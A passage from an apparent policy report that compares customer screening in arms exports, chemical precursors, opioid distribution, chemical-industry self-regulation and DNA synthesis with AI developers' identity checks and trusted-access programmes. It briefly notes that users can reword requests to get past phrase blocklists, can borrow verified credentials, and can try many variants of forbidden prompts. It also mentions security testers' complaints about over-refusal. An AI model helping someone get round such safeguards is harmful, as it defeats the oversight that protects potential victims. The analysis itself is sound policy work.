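The checks also cover less than 1% of exported items each year, according to the Office of Inspector General, which criticised how staff chose what to check. The Bureau completed 1,840 checks in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment. Specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand, which one senior official likened to "finding a needle in a haystack". One specialist looked at sales from the past 12 months, while another went back five years.

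Bad results did not always have consequences. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks never produced an investigative lead. Fifteen of the parties whom officials could not verify never went on the Bureau's watch list, and another went on it after 706 days. One company, supposedly based in Hong Kong, had no premises there and did not answer the request for a check. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

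Governments that receive American weapons are also treated leniently. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, found that by February 2025 the Pentagon was tracking more than 150 possible violations of the terms. The State Department had told Congress of three since 2019, according to The Intercept (2025).

### What a signature changes

Asking customers to promise lawful use does not reduce the share who are dishonest if everyone signs. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants (1%) intend to misuse what they get. If all 1,000 sign, the supplier still has ten dishonest customers among 1,000.

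Now suppose the supplier adds a check that stops 30% of the dishonest applicants and never turns away an honest one. Three dishonest applicants are gone and seven remain among 997, which is about 0.7%. More generally, if a share *d* of applicants is dishonest, and the check stops a fraction *s* of them along with a fraction *f* of the honest ones, the dishonest share afterwards is

*d*(1 − *s*) / [*d*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)]

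If everyone signs, *s* and *f* are both zero and the formula returns *d*. If the 30% check also rejects 5% of honest applicants, the supplier turns away about 50 honest people to stop three dishonest ones, and the share is 0.74%. If the supplier runs the original check on only a random one in a hundred applicants, the share falls from 1% to 0.997%.

Export inspections have about that coverage. They can do better than random selection only if officials choose the right sales to inspect, so the auditors' complaints about targeting matter. An inspection after delivery is also too late to stop that sale, though it may prevent a later one.

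The signature is still worth having, partly because asking for it may deter some dishonest applicants. The first calculation assumed that all ten would sign. If the form deters two of them, eight remain among 998 applicants, and the dishonest share falls from 1% to 0.8% before anyone has checked anything. It is hard to know how often this happens, because people who decide not to apply leave no record.

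A declaration also gives investigators a name to start from. Switzerland could hold the Emirates to account for the grenades because the Emirates had signed for them. A declaration makes it easier to act against a dishonest customer too, because the supplier only has to show that the statement was false, which is usually simpler than showing what harm followed. These benefits mostly come after something has gone wrong, and they depend on somebody following up.

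### What AI developers ask

Nearly every AI customer makes the weakest kind of declaration by accepting a usage policy when opening an account. The developer learns nothing from this about who the customer is. Since 2025, developers have added checks for customers who want more access, as the table shows.

| Step | What the customer supplies | What the developer can confirm | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
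| Usage policy | Agreement to the rules | Nothing about the customer | Nobody who agrees |
| OpenAI's organisation verification | Photo ID and a link to the organisation | That a real person stands behind the account | People without ID from a permitted country |
| OpenAI's Daybreak, for individuals | ID, a paid plan and a physical security key | Identity, age and possession of the key | Under-18s and some regions |
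| Anthropic's Defense Access | ID, business details for organisations, and a description of the work | That the person or business exists | Free-plan users |
| Anthropic's Red Team Access | The same, plus proof of security testing work | Professional standing | Individuals; more than 75 users |
| Anthropic's Specialized Access | The same, plus authority to test critical systems | Professional standing and authority, in a review with the US government | Individuals; more than 25 users |

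OpenAI announced organisation verification in April 2025. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected it to help keep out developers from hostile countries and to tie each developer to one organisation. The analyst Avivah Litan pointed out to IT Brew (2025) that it verified the organisation, not each user. A company with 500 staff could pass with one employee's passport. In April 2026, Anthropic started asking some users for ID when they tried to use certain capabilities or during what it called routine integrity checks, TechRadar reported. Anthropic does not accept photocopies or digital IDs, and an outside company, Persona, holds the documents.

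The trusted-access programmes go further by offering fewer refusals to customers who pass the checks. Both companies' models normally refuse some requests that security professionals have good reason to make, such as requests for help proving that a flaw in their employer's software is exploitable. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It now calls the programme Daybreak.

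OpenAI's form for businesses closely resembles an end-user certificate. The applicant attests that the answers are accurate and that they have authority to sign, then goes through an ID check and a check of basic company information. Under OpenAI's terms, the customer may use the access only for authorised, defensive security work by its own staff. It must report any change in its answers, and a false answer is a material breach of contract. The customer also agrees to cover third-party claims arising from use that violates the terms, without the usual limits on its liability. OpenAI says it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

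Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a programme that has had three tiers since October 2026. The lowest tier covers defensive work such as analysing malware, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. The middle tier, for firms and teams that attack systems with the owner's permission, requires evidence that Anthropic can check independently, such as recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference, so a good firm less than a year old may have to wait. The top tier covers testing systems such as power grids.

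Much of this evidence concerns identity and competence, which are easier to verify than intentions. A skilled tester with a real passport and employer could still attack somebody without permission. Several of the stricter requirements are also declarations. Organisations attest that they run background checks on staff, and in-house testing teams confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test.

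These programmes mostly exclude customers' own clients. A security firm needs separate approval from Anthropic before using its access on work for clients, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model themselves. OpenAI limits access to the customer's own personnel. These rules keep the model's users close enough to the customer for its declaration to be meaningful, but they also exclude many legitimate products.

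Developers have asked customers for such declarations less in biology than in cybersecurity. OpenAI's special access programme for life-science customers is the nearest equivalent to the cybersecurity programmes. Anthropic does not relax its biology safeguards for customers approved under any tier of its cyber programme.

A developer that runs the model itself is much better placed than an arms exporter to check a customer's declaration, because it can compare the stated purpose with the requests as they arrive. The exporter may see its rifles again once in several years, if the buyer agrees. In April 2026 Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form excluded customers with zero data retention. The current programme still requires retention by default, with an exception for internal work by organisations that Anthropic has exempted from retention on its most capable models. Even so, a request to test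 a bank's login page looks the same whether or not the bank agreed to the test. Asking for a customer's purpose also makes it hard for the developer to claim later that it had no way of knowing it.

### Stolen and borrowed accounts

All these checks establish who opened an account, but somebody else may be using it. A criminal who cannot pass an identity check might steal or buy the login of someone who has passed one. Neither company's programme rules include figures on how often this happens, but the rules show that both companies take it seriously.

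OpenAI required individual members to have a physical security key by 1 October 2026, though Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* had given the deadline as 1 September. The secret on the key cannot be copied to another device, so a thief who tricks a user into revealing a password still can't log in. Anthropic makes Defense Access customers replace their API keys (the codes that let software use an account) at least every seven days, and will stop accepting them in that tier from 15 December. It also limits the number of users in the two higher tiers. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number of users is back within the limit.

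These measures work better against theft than against lending. A physical key doesn't identify the person touching it, so a member who wants to help a friend can hand it over. OpenAI's terms forbid businesses to share their approved credentials with third parties and require them to report suspected misuse, but a business that deliberately shares its credentials is unlikely to report itself.

The developer's own check can also fail. In 2026 OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked some users to verify again. It did not say how many accounts were affected or whether anyone had misused them. OpenAI's terms make an approved business customer responsible for everything done with its credentials. If an outsider borrows them, OpenAI can still hold the business to account, though it may not know who typed the requests.

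## Monitoring sales of precursor chemicals and controlled drugs

A supplier can also learn something about its customers from what they buy. Governments rely on this to control precursors, which are chemicals with lawful uses that people can also turn into explosives, weapons or illegal drugs. A farmer and a bomb-maker may want the same product, and the shop that sells it will not see what either does with it. Manufacturers of prescription painkillers do not see how people use their products either. The law has required both trades to look out for misuse for years, so there is some evidence of what such duties achieve.

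### Explosives precursors in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) has applied since February 2021. As adopted, it bars members of the public from buying, owning or using nine substances above set concentrations. Another nine stay on open sale, but sellers must report suspicious purchases of all eighteen, whatever the concentration.

A hobbyist who needs a stronger product can apply for a licence, if their country offers one. The regulation allows licences for only four of the nine restricted substances. Officials consider why the applicant needs the chemical and how they will store it, whether a weaker product would do, and whether the applicant has a criminal record anywhere in the EU. A licence lasts three years at most. At every sale, the seller checks the licence and proof of identity, and writes the amount sold on the licence.

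Businesses don't need a licence, but they do have to say who they are and why they want the chemical. If a cleaning company orders a restricted chemical, the wholesaler asks for proof of identity from the company's representative, the company's name, address and registration number, its line of business, and the intended use of the chemical. The EU's model form resembles the end-user certificates used in the arms trade. Whoever signs it promises to use the product only as stated and to resell it only to customers who make a similar declaration.

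The wholesaler then has to judge whether the stated use fits the customer's business. A language school, for example, would have trouble passing this check. The wholesaler can rely on the check for a year, unless a new order differs significantly from earlier ones. It must keep the information for 18 months in case inspectors or the police ask for it.

The regulation also lists warning signs, such as a customer who cannot explain the intended use, wants an unusual quantity or combination, refuses to prove their identity, or insists on an unusual payment method, such as a large amount of cash. The seller may refuse the sale, but either way it must report the customer within 24 hours to a national contact point that is open day and night. This duty also covers attempted purchases, which matters because a customer turned away by one shop can try another.

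The 24-hour reporting deadline starts when the seller considers a purchase suspicious, so a seller that never looked for suspicious purchases would have nothing to report. The regulation closes this gap by also requiring sellers to have reasonable procedures for detecting them.

Online marketplaces must have such procedures as well, although they only connect buyers with sellers and do not have to check anyone's identity. The regulation's preamble states that this is not a duty to monitor everything, and that a marketplace should not be liable under the regulation for a purchase it missed if its procedures were appropriate, reasonable and proportionate. AI developers' objection that they cannot see every use would have less force against a duty of this kind.

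It is hard to say how many attacks these rules prevent, because bombings are too rare for before-and-after comparisons to tell us much. According to the preamble, the previous rules, from 2013, had not adequately stopped criminals from getting precursors. Bomb-makers also adapt. The European Commission has cited a European report on terrorism which found that in 2021 they were using one familiar kind of homemade explosive less and other kinds more. Drug controls are easier to study, because researchers can track drug prices and users' hospital visits.

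### Notices between governments and limits at the pharmacy

Governments run the main international control on drug precursors under a 1988 United Nations convention. Before a shipment of a listed chemical leaves, the exporting country sends the importing country a pre-export notification naming the buyer, the substance and the quantity. The importing country can then check that the buyer exists and has a plausible need, and can ask the exporting country to stop the shipment. Since 2006 governments have exchanged these notices through an online system run by the International Narcotics Control Board.

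The timing is better than for some American exports under the chemical weapons treaty, because officials see the details before the goods leave. The importing government can also add up orders from several countries. If a small company orders a modest amount from each of five exporters, none of them has reason to worry, but the total may be far more than the company could use. However, a shipment normally goes ahead if the importing government doesn't reply in time, and unlisted chemicals need no notice.

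In the United States, the best-known precursor is pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in cold medicines that people can turn into methamphetamine. Since 2006, federal law has required pharmacies to keep it behind the counter, ask for photo ID and have the buyer sign a log. A customer may buy up to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days.

A pharmacy's paper log records only its own sales, so a buyer could visit ten pharmacies and stay within the limit at each. Many states responded by requiring pharmacies to use linked electronic logs. When a sale would take the customer over the limit, the pharmacist receives an alert to refuse it. This works well against one person who visits ten pharmacies, but much less well against ten people buying for the same producer, because no individual's purchases exceed the limit.

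### How the methamphetamine market responded

In mid-1995 the US government cut off much of the supply of methamphetamine precursors, mainly by targeting two suppliers that together had provided more than half of the precursors used nationally. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) compares the market before and after this sudden disruption.

The immediate effects were large. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50%, admissions for drug treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Felony arrests for methamphetamine halved, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

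Most of these effects did not last. The price returned to its original level within four months, and purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months. Still, fewer people were ill for a year or more, which is a considerable benefit from action against a few companies. *Precursor to crime*, a thesis at Baylor University, points out that the data came from California alone, so the market may have recovered faster or slower elsewhere.

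The effect of a rule seems to depend on which producers it reaches. Cunningham and Liu tracked hospital admissions through several rounds of federal rules from 1989 onwards. They found that admissions fell sharply after rules on the forms of the chemicals that large producers used, but that a rule on forms popular with small producers had little effect. This fits the events of 1995, when the government disrupted the wholesale supply.

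Limits on pharmacy sales mostly affect small producers. When states restricted over-the-counter sales of cold medicines, the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state fell by about 36%, but methamphetamine use and drug arrests did not change detectably. Users could apparently get supplies from other states. Much of the production for the American market also moved to Mexico, where American pharmacy rules do not apply.

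Oregon went further in 2006 and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine. Police found far fewer methamphetamine laboratories there afterwards, but the number had started to fall before the rule and also fell in neighbouring states, so the rule can't account for the whole decline.

A rule that fails to reduce drug use may still do some good if it reduces the number of home laboratories, which catch fire, poison the people who live in them and attract other crime. D'Este, an economist at the University of Warwick, reached a more favourable conclusion about the over-the-counter restrictions. He estimated an elasticity of crime to laboratories of 0.2 to 0.3, so a 36% fall in laboratories would go with a fall in crime of roughly 7% to 11%.

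Restricting precursors can also have side effects. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* is a time-series study of the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated the market. It found that after the country restricted precursors, non-fatal poisonings did not improve, and organised crime and foreign groups became more involved. It is easier for restrictions to drive out small producers who depend on the local pharmacy than gangs that can import in bulk.

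Similarly, American precursor controls in 1989 and 2006 affected cocaine availability, but only temporarily, according to *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy*. The paper adds that nobody is sure why those controls had an effect when other efforts did not.

### New chemicals and missing reports

Drug producers can also switch to a chemical that is not on the list. Since about 2010 they have used "designer precursors", which are chemically close to controlled substances and have no known lawful use outside research. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), these made up about 90% of the 142.5 tonnes of key precursors that authorities seized in the EU in 2023.

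The report follows one series of designer precursors for amphetamine. The EU controlled the first in late 2013, and seizures of it dropped significantly. A replacement appeared in 2018. Producers expected the EU to ban it too, and they had switched to another by the time the ban came in 2020. Controlling a new substance can easily take the EU a year, which is longer than it takes to design one. The cycle has continued since. The EU's drugs agency (EUDA, 2026) assessed nine more substances in 2025, and EU-wide controls on them began in September 2026.

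Seizures are an imperfect guide to what producers use, because they also depend on where the police look. But seizures of each substance drop after it is banned and seizures of the next one rise, which is hard to explain unless producers are switching. Several countries, including the United States, Canada and China, now control whole families of related chemicals at once, and the EU may follow. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026) reports that two committees of the European Parliament backed a ban on designer precursors in November, by 85 votes to four. Researchers could still use some of them after notifying the authorities or getting a licence.

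The committees also want sellers to report suspicious transactions involving unlisted precursors, though sellers report few involving listed ones. In 2023, 16 member states received 324 reports of suspicious drug precursor transactions, according to the European Commission. Three countries received about two-thirds of them, and seven countries reported none. In the same year, authorities made about 1,900 seizures of traditional precursors, the kind diverted from lawful trade.

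The two figures don't give a detection rate, because one diverted shipment can lead to several seizures and a prompt report may stop a diversion before there is anything to seize. Even so, it is unlikely that seven countries had no suspicious customers all year. The Commission suggests that some traders don't know the rules or how people make drugs. National authorities share the guidelines for spotting suspicious transactions only with companies they trust, presumably to keep them from traffickers, which leaves other sellers unsure what to look for.

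Traders in the EU spend an estimated €22.5 million a year on customers' declarations about drug precursors. Traders interviewed by the Commission's consultants described the declarations as inefficient and easy to falsify. Much of the effort goes into checking customers who are probably honest and who are buying substances that many traffickers have stopped using.

### What Mallinckrodt could see

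American law requires companies that make or distribute controlled drugs to run a system for detecting suspicious orders and to report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Between 2008 and 2011, the most important of these drugs was probably oxycodone, a powerful opioid painkiller. Florida pain clinics were selling it in enormous quantities to people who were addicted to it or resold it in other states.

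Mallinckrodt was one of the largest makers of generic oxycodone. It sold to distributors, which sold to pharmacies and clinics, which sold to patients. An Associated Press analysis carried by KSL NewsRadio found that Mallinckrodt's American subsidiary shipped more than 2.2 billion high-potency oxycodone pills between 2006 and 2014. Federal investigators contended that 500 million of the company's pills went to Florida between 2008 and 2012, which was 66% of all the oxycodone sold there.

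The government found that Mallinckrodt learned who bought from its direct customers through the way it gave discounts, so it could not claim, as AI developers do, to know only its direct customers. In an example with invented prices, a distributor buys a bottle of pills from the manufacturer for $100. A pharmacy has negotiated a price of $80 with the manufacturer, so the distributor sells it the bottle for $80 and asks the manufacturer for the missing $20. To get this refund, called a chargeback, the distributor has to tell the manufacturer which pharmacy bought the pills and how many.

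In July 2017 Mallinckrodt agreed to pay $35 million in a settlement. *Mallinckrodt agrees to pay record $35 million settlement*, a statement by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of New York, defines suspicious orders as those unusual in frequency, size or other patterns. The government alleged that Mallinckrodt had no effective system for detecting such orders and had supplied more and more oxycodone without notifying the DEA. In the agreement, the Department of Justice alleged that the company knew about the pattern of excessive sales and continued to encourage them. Part of the settlement concerned poor record-keeping at a factory.

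No court ruled on these allegations. Mallinckrodt (2017) denied breaking the law, admitted no liability and said the DEA had repeatedly commended its monitoring programme. According to the law firm Constantine Cannon's *The Government's Struggle to Hold Opioid Manufacturers Accountable*, the company accepted that what was happening in Florida was a problem but denied having a duty to report it. The U.S. Attorney's Office wrote only that the settlement "advances the DEA's position" that manufacturers should know their customer's customer.

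The settlement did change the company's conduct. Mallinckrodt agreed to analyse chargeback and similar data and to report its distributors' suspicious sales to the DEA. A larger agreement followed in 2020, with a payment of at least $1.6 billion and court-enforced terms to prevent diversion, according to the Florida Attorney General's *$1.6 Billion Global Agreement with Opioid Manufacturer*. The monitoring has gone on for years. *Thirteenth Monitor Report* (Kerlikowske, 2025), an independent review of the company's compliance, devotes about two-thirds of its pages to direct and downstream customers.

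The government had not made full use of its own data either. Manufacturers and distributors already reported their oxycodone sales to the DEA, so its records covered every company in the market. A distributor sees only its own sales to a pharmacy, but the DEA could have seen that the same pharmacy was buying from four others. Since 2018, the DEA has let companies look up how many other suppliers have sold a particular drug to a customer in the previous six months, but not the suppliers' names.

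### Data that a supplier holds but does not examine

Mallinckrodt collected chargeback data to pay the right discounts. The data already included the names and quantities needed to find suspicious pharmacies, so no new surveillance was necessary. When a supplier says it cannot see what happens downstream, it is worth asking what it already records for commercial reasons. A company that has such records but has never looked through them is in a weaker position than one that has none.

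An AI developer's billing records, which it keeps even for zero-retention customers, are similar to a chemical or drug supplier's sales records. Without reading any conversations, the developer can check these records and may also be able to tell from user codes whether one person accounts for most of a business's traffic.

The duty to examine data one already holds is reasonable in principle, but examining AI billing records would probably catch less misuse than examining pill orders did. Chargeback data was useful because there is a limit to how much oxycodone a town's patients could need. If a pharmacy in a town of 3,000 people orders enough for a city, an analyst can tell that something is wrong without knowing who the patients are. There is no comparable limit on how many words a business might want from a model. A sudden rise in use may mean fraud, or it may mean that the company has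 launched a product.

A duty that covers only existing data also gives companies a reason to keep less of it. Mallinckrodt could not easily stop collecting chargeback data, because it needed the data to work out what it owed its distributors. An AI developer can offer zero data retention, and many customers will welcome it. The EU's explosives rules avoid this problem by requiring sellers to collect certain information and keep it for 18 months. But a conversation with a chatbot may contain a medical history or a company's unpublished accounts, so storing every conversation for 18 months would be a much greater intrusion than storing sales records that contain a name, a product and a quantity.

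A developer could keep account and payment details for a year or more, and conversations for a few weeks or not at all. The preamble to the explosives regulation justifies long storage on the ground that a bomb may go off long after the sale. Some misuse of AI may also cause harm long after the model was used, and the account holder's identity would often be a good place for investigators to start.

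### What carries over to AI

Quantity limits are the part of the chemical system least suited to AI. They work because a given weight of precursor makes only so much of a drug and is used up in the process. The producer has to keep buying more, and each purchase is another chance for somebody to notice. A model's answer can be reused, so a fraudster can send one good email written by a model to 10,000 people. Somebody who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using the model without going back to the developer.

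The amount of use is also a poor measure of danger. A novelist might generate a million words in a month and harm nobody, while a few hundred words of advice on a weapon could be very harmful. Volume is more useful as a warning sign, for example that somebody is trying many variants of a forbidden prompt.

Requests to an AI model are also harder to inspect than drug sales. A pharmacist needs to know only which medicine the customer wants and how much. Judging a request to a model requires a person or an automated system to interpret its content, which is more intrusive and leaves more room for error.

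Designer precursors are a closer parallel. A developer that blocked a list of phrases would be like a government that bans one chemical at a time, because users can always reword their requests. A classifier that looks for a type of request is more like a ban on a whole family of chemicals. Such classifiers and bans are harder to get round, but they also stop more innocent people. Some chemical companies told the Commission that research on new substances had become more difficult, and security testers make a similar complaint about models' refusals. The exemption for researchers in the European Parliament's draft is similar to the trusted-access programmes for cybersecurity.

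Reporting duties could extend to AI developers with few changes. Most of the warning signs in the explosives regulation concern how the customer behaves, and a developer could look for them when an organisation applies for special access. An applicant might be unable to explain the work, refuse to prove who they are or pay in an unusual way. A developer that turns such an applicant away without reporting them protects only its own service. The shortage of reports about drug precursors suggests that a legal duty alone would not be enough, and that developers would also need to know what to look for and whom to tell.

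Tracing could work wherever there is a contract. The declaration for restricted chemicals passes down the chain with each resale. A developer could require businesses that build on its API to know their users, keep records for a set period and pass the same terms on. The developer would not need the users' names. If somebody reported a harm, investigators could go from the developer to the business to the user, as they go from a manufacturer to a wholesaler to a shop. Tracing fails for downloaded weights, because anyone who has them can pass on a perfect copy without signing anything and still keep the model.

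Pooling records may be the most useful of these ideas. A user whom one developer bans can open an account with another, just as a buyer of cold medicine can walk to the next pharmacy. The electronic pharmacy logs and the DEA's lookup service let competitors share a warning without showing each other their full customer lists. Doing the same for AI would be technically awkward, because the scrambled codes that businesses attach to their users match across companies only if everyone scrambles the same detail in the same way. Even then, a person with two email addresses would have two codes. Mistakes would also do more harm. A pharmacy customer who reaches the limit can buy again the next month, but a wrong entry on a shared list of suspected fraudsters could shut an innocent person out of every major model.

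Few companies run the most capable AI models, so a reporting system for them would have far fewer members to train than one for the chemical trade. In 2023 the EU had about 4,000 active licences and registrations for trading in drug precursors, and roughly 92% of the companies were small or medium-sized. But Williams and colleagues consider downstream developers so numerous and varied that regulating them directly could be impractical, and they expect that rules on the original developers will be necessary.

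The methamphetamine studies suggest that, under such rules, users whom the large developers exclude would look for other suppliers, and some would turn to models they can run themselves. The gain might be a delay of some months, as it was in 1995. A delay could be valuable against attacks on software, because the software's makers can use the time to find and fix its flaws. Against payment fraud, it would spare the people fraudsters would have cheated in those months but do little for anyone afterwards.

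## Voluntary stewardship programmes

Pharmacies and makers of prescription opioids check on their customers because the law requires it. Other industries have voluntarily set up stewardship programmes to keep their products safe after they are sold. AI developers have made many similar promises, but most are too recent for anyone to have measured their effects. The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, has run in the United States since 1989, and researchers have compared its members' pollution and accidents with those of non-members.

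### How Responsible Care works

In 1984 a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the whole industry's reputation suffered. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990 (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). Its main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership. Companies that disliked the programme could still leave the association. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of Responsible Care, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

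The original programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Most concerned a company's own plants, but the code on product stewardship covered what happened after a sale. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (1991), as the Council was then called, told members in a letter that this code encouraged suppliers, distributors and customers to handle products responsibly. A company selling a corrosive cleaner, for example, should work out how buyers might mishandle it, tell them how to store it, and find out whether they follow that advice. According to Nash (2002) in *Industry Codes of Practice*, reviewers who visited a member would ask how it tracked its customers' performance.

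The codes told companies which practices to adopt but set no targets for results. King and Lenox point out that a member could have met the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the assessments. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did.

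In 1994 the association began offering its members outside reviews. Reviewers checked whether a company had, for example, a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. About half the members had been reviewed by July 2000, and each reviewed company decided who could read its report. The association made certification by independent auditors compulsory from 2005.

### Free riding and adverse selection

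Companies that share a reputation have a reason to cooperate, but each also has a reason to leave the work to the others. Suppose a safety improvement costs a chemical company $1 million and is worth $3 million to the industry because it slightly increases public trust. If ten companies of equal size share that benefit, the one that pays gets back $300,000 and loses $700,000. It would do better by free riding, which means doing nothing and benefiting from the improvements the other nine pay for. A company with half the industry's business would get back $1.5 million, so it would make the improvement even if nobody else did. This may be why large companies tend to lead such programmes.

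Voluntary programmes can suffer from adverse selection, in which companies with bad records have the most reason to join. Membership makes them look like their cleaner competitors. King and Lenox add that a member could cite the programme after an accident as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. If nobody turns such companies away, the programme may attract the ones it was meant to reassure the public about. Once they have joined and face less pressure, they may also make less effort than before.

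Economists who take this view expect programmes without penalties to fail. Other scholars think informal pressure can be enough. A chief executive whose company ranks last among its peers may be embarrassed into improving it, and managers who meet regularly may learn cheaper ways to cut pollution or come to care more about it.

### What happened to pollution and accidents

King and Lenox tested these predictions on 3,606 chemical plants that reported their toxic emissions to the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant would normally emit given its size and line of business. They then compared members of Responsible Care with other companies.

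The companies that joined were larger and better known than those that did not, and they polluted more for their size and sector. Members also improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Few companies joined or left in those years, which limited what this method could detect. The results therefore do not establish that the programme made pollution worse, but King and Lenox also found no sign that membership had sped up improvement. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at about their old rate.

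Comparing companies that join a voluntary programme with those that don't can mislead if the two groups differ in ways the data don't show. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They needed factors that would make a company more likely to join without directly changing pollution at the plant being studied, such as the situation of the company's other plants. An earlier draft of the paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. Pressure from regulators over a plant in New Jersey might make joining more worthwhile for Dow, but it would not itself make Dow clean up a plant in Louisiana. The method would go wrong if Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana.

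Their result was worse for the programme, with membership in Responsible Care raising toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by an average of 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase offset nearly four years of decline.

The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of only 0.66. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but both estimates favour the programme.

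The difference may arise because an accident wrecks the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, whereas emissions mostly harm other people. A company needs less outside pressure to prevent harm that it would suffer itself. Misuse of an AI model is more like emissions, because a fraudster's victims are usually strangers to the developer.

### Whether outside auditors helped

King and Lenox's study seems to have had some effect on the industry. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that the association resisted at first, then changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a way to discipline companies that fell short. He thought the changes were working, and cited a 2005 article that he wrote with Lenox and Ann Terlaak. But certification became compulsory only that year, so the article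 could not have measured the effect of compulsory certification.

Two later studies could test the effect of third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on members' emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Certification clearly did not have a large effect, though both studies could have missed a small one.

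This may be because the auditors certify that a company has a system for managing safety and the environment, and a company can have an excellent system without reducing its emissions. The Council still relies heavily on audits. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo them. It also reports that members' emissions of sulphur oxides had fallen by 45% since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2% as more facilities reported them. These figures cannot show what the programme contributed without figures for non-members.

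### Knowledge, norms and the courts

Supporters of voluntary programmes can argue that comparing members with non-members misses part of the benefit. If members work out better ways to prevent pollution and discuss them at conferences, other companies can copy those methods. A successful programme might then produce no difference between the two groups, because both improved. The faster progress of non-members after 1990 is consistent with this. King and Lenox suggest another explanation, that the programme drew campaigners' attention to the companies that had stayed out.

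Responsible Care gave the chemical industry some of what it wanted. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the programme began. The public may have been right to be reassured about accidents, if Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's estimates are correct, but it had less reason to be reassured about pollution.

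Voluntary standards can also acquire legal force. In American negligence cases, courts ask whether a company took reasonable care, and they often look at what its industry normally does. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that voluntary AI standards therefore already matter in court, even where no statute mentions them. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't carry one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo.

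The tugboat case shows that following common practice is not always a defence, which should reassure people who worry that an industry will set itself low standards. The case is less helpful when a standard is demanding and few companies follow it. The standard is evidence that a precaution is possible, but the injured person must still persuade the court that omitting it was unreasonable. As King and Lenox noted, a company can also cite its membership of a weak programme as evidence in its favour.

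### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA run a voluntary programme that is a closer parallel to AI than Responsible Care is. A laboratory sends a company a genetic sequence as text, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. Most orders are for ordinary research, but somebody could order pieces of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin. In 2009 several companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders and customers.

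Software first compares the ordered DNA sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into who the customer is and why they want the DNA. Both checks are necessary because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a virus, and a customer whose documents are in order may request something that no ordinary project needs. The seller has the customer's identity, the stated purpose and the requested sequence before it supplies anything, but it does not see what happens afterwards.

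The consortium's members account for most of the market, but anyone planning to misuse DNA will look for a seller that doesn't screen. Screening takes time and skilled staff, so a company that skips it can also be cheaper and faster for honest customers. Members pay for screening, but every seller benefits if there is no disaster. In tests, researchers have also got disguised or divided orders past many sellers, including some that screen.

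Governments have started to move towards mandatory screening. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from sellers that screen, which put pressure on sellers through their customers. An executive order of May 2025 called for the framework to be revised or replaced. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding rules as part of its Biotech Act.

AI developers that run their own models could screen requests and customers in much the same way, and their trusted-access programmes already combine both kinds of screening. Their task is harder in one respect, because chatbot users expect an answer in seconds, whereas a DNA company can hold a suspicious order for days while it calls the customer.

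### What AI developers have promised

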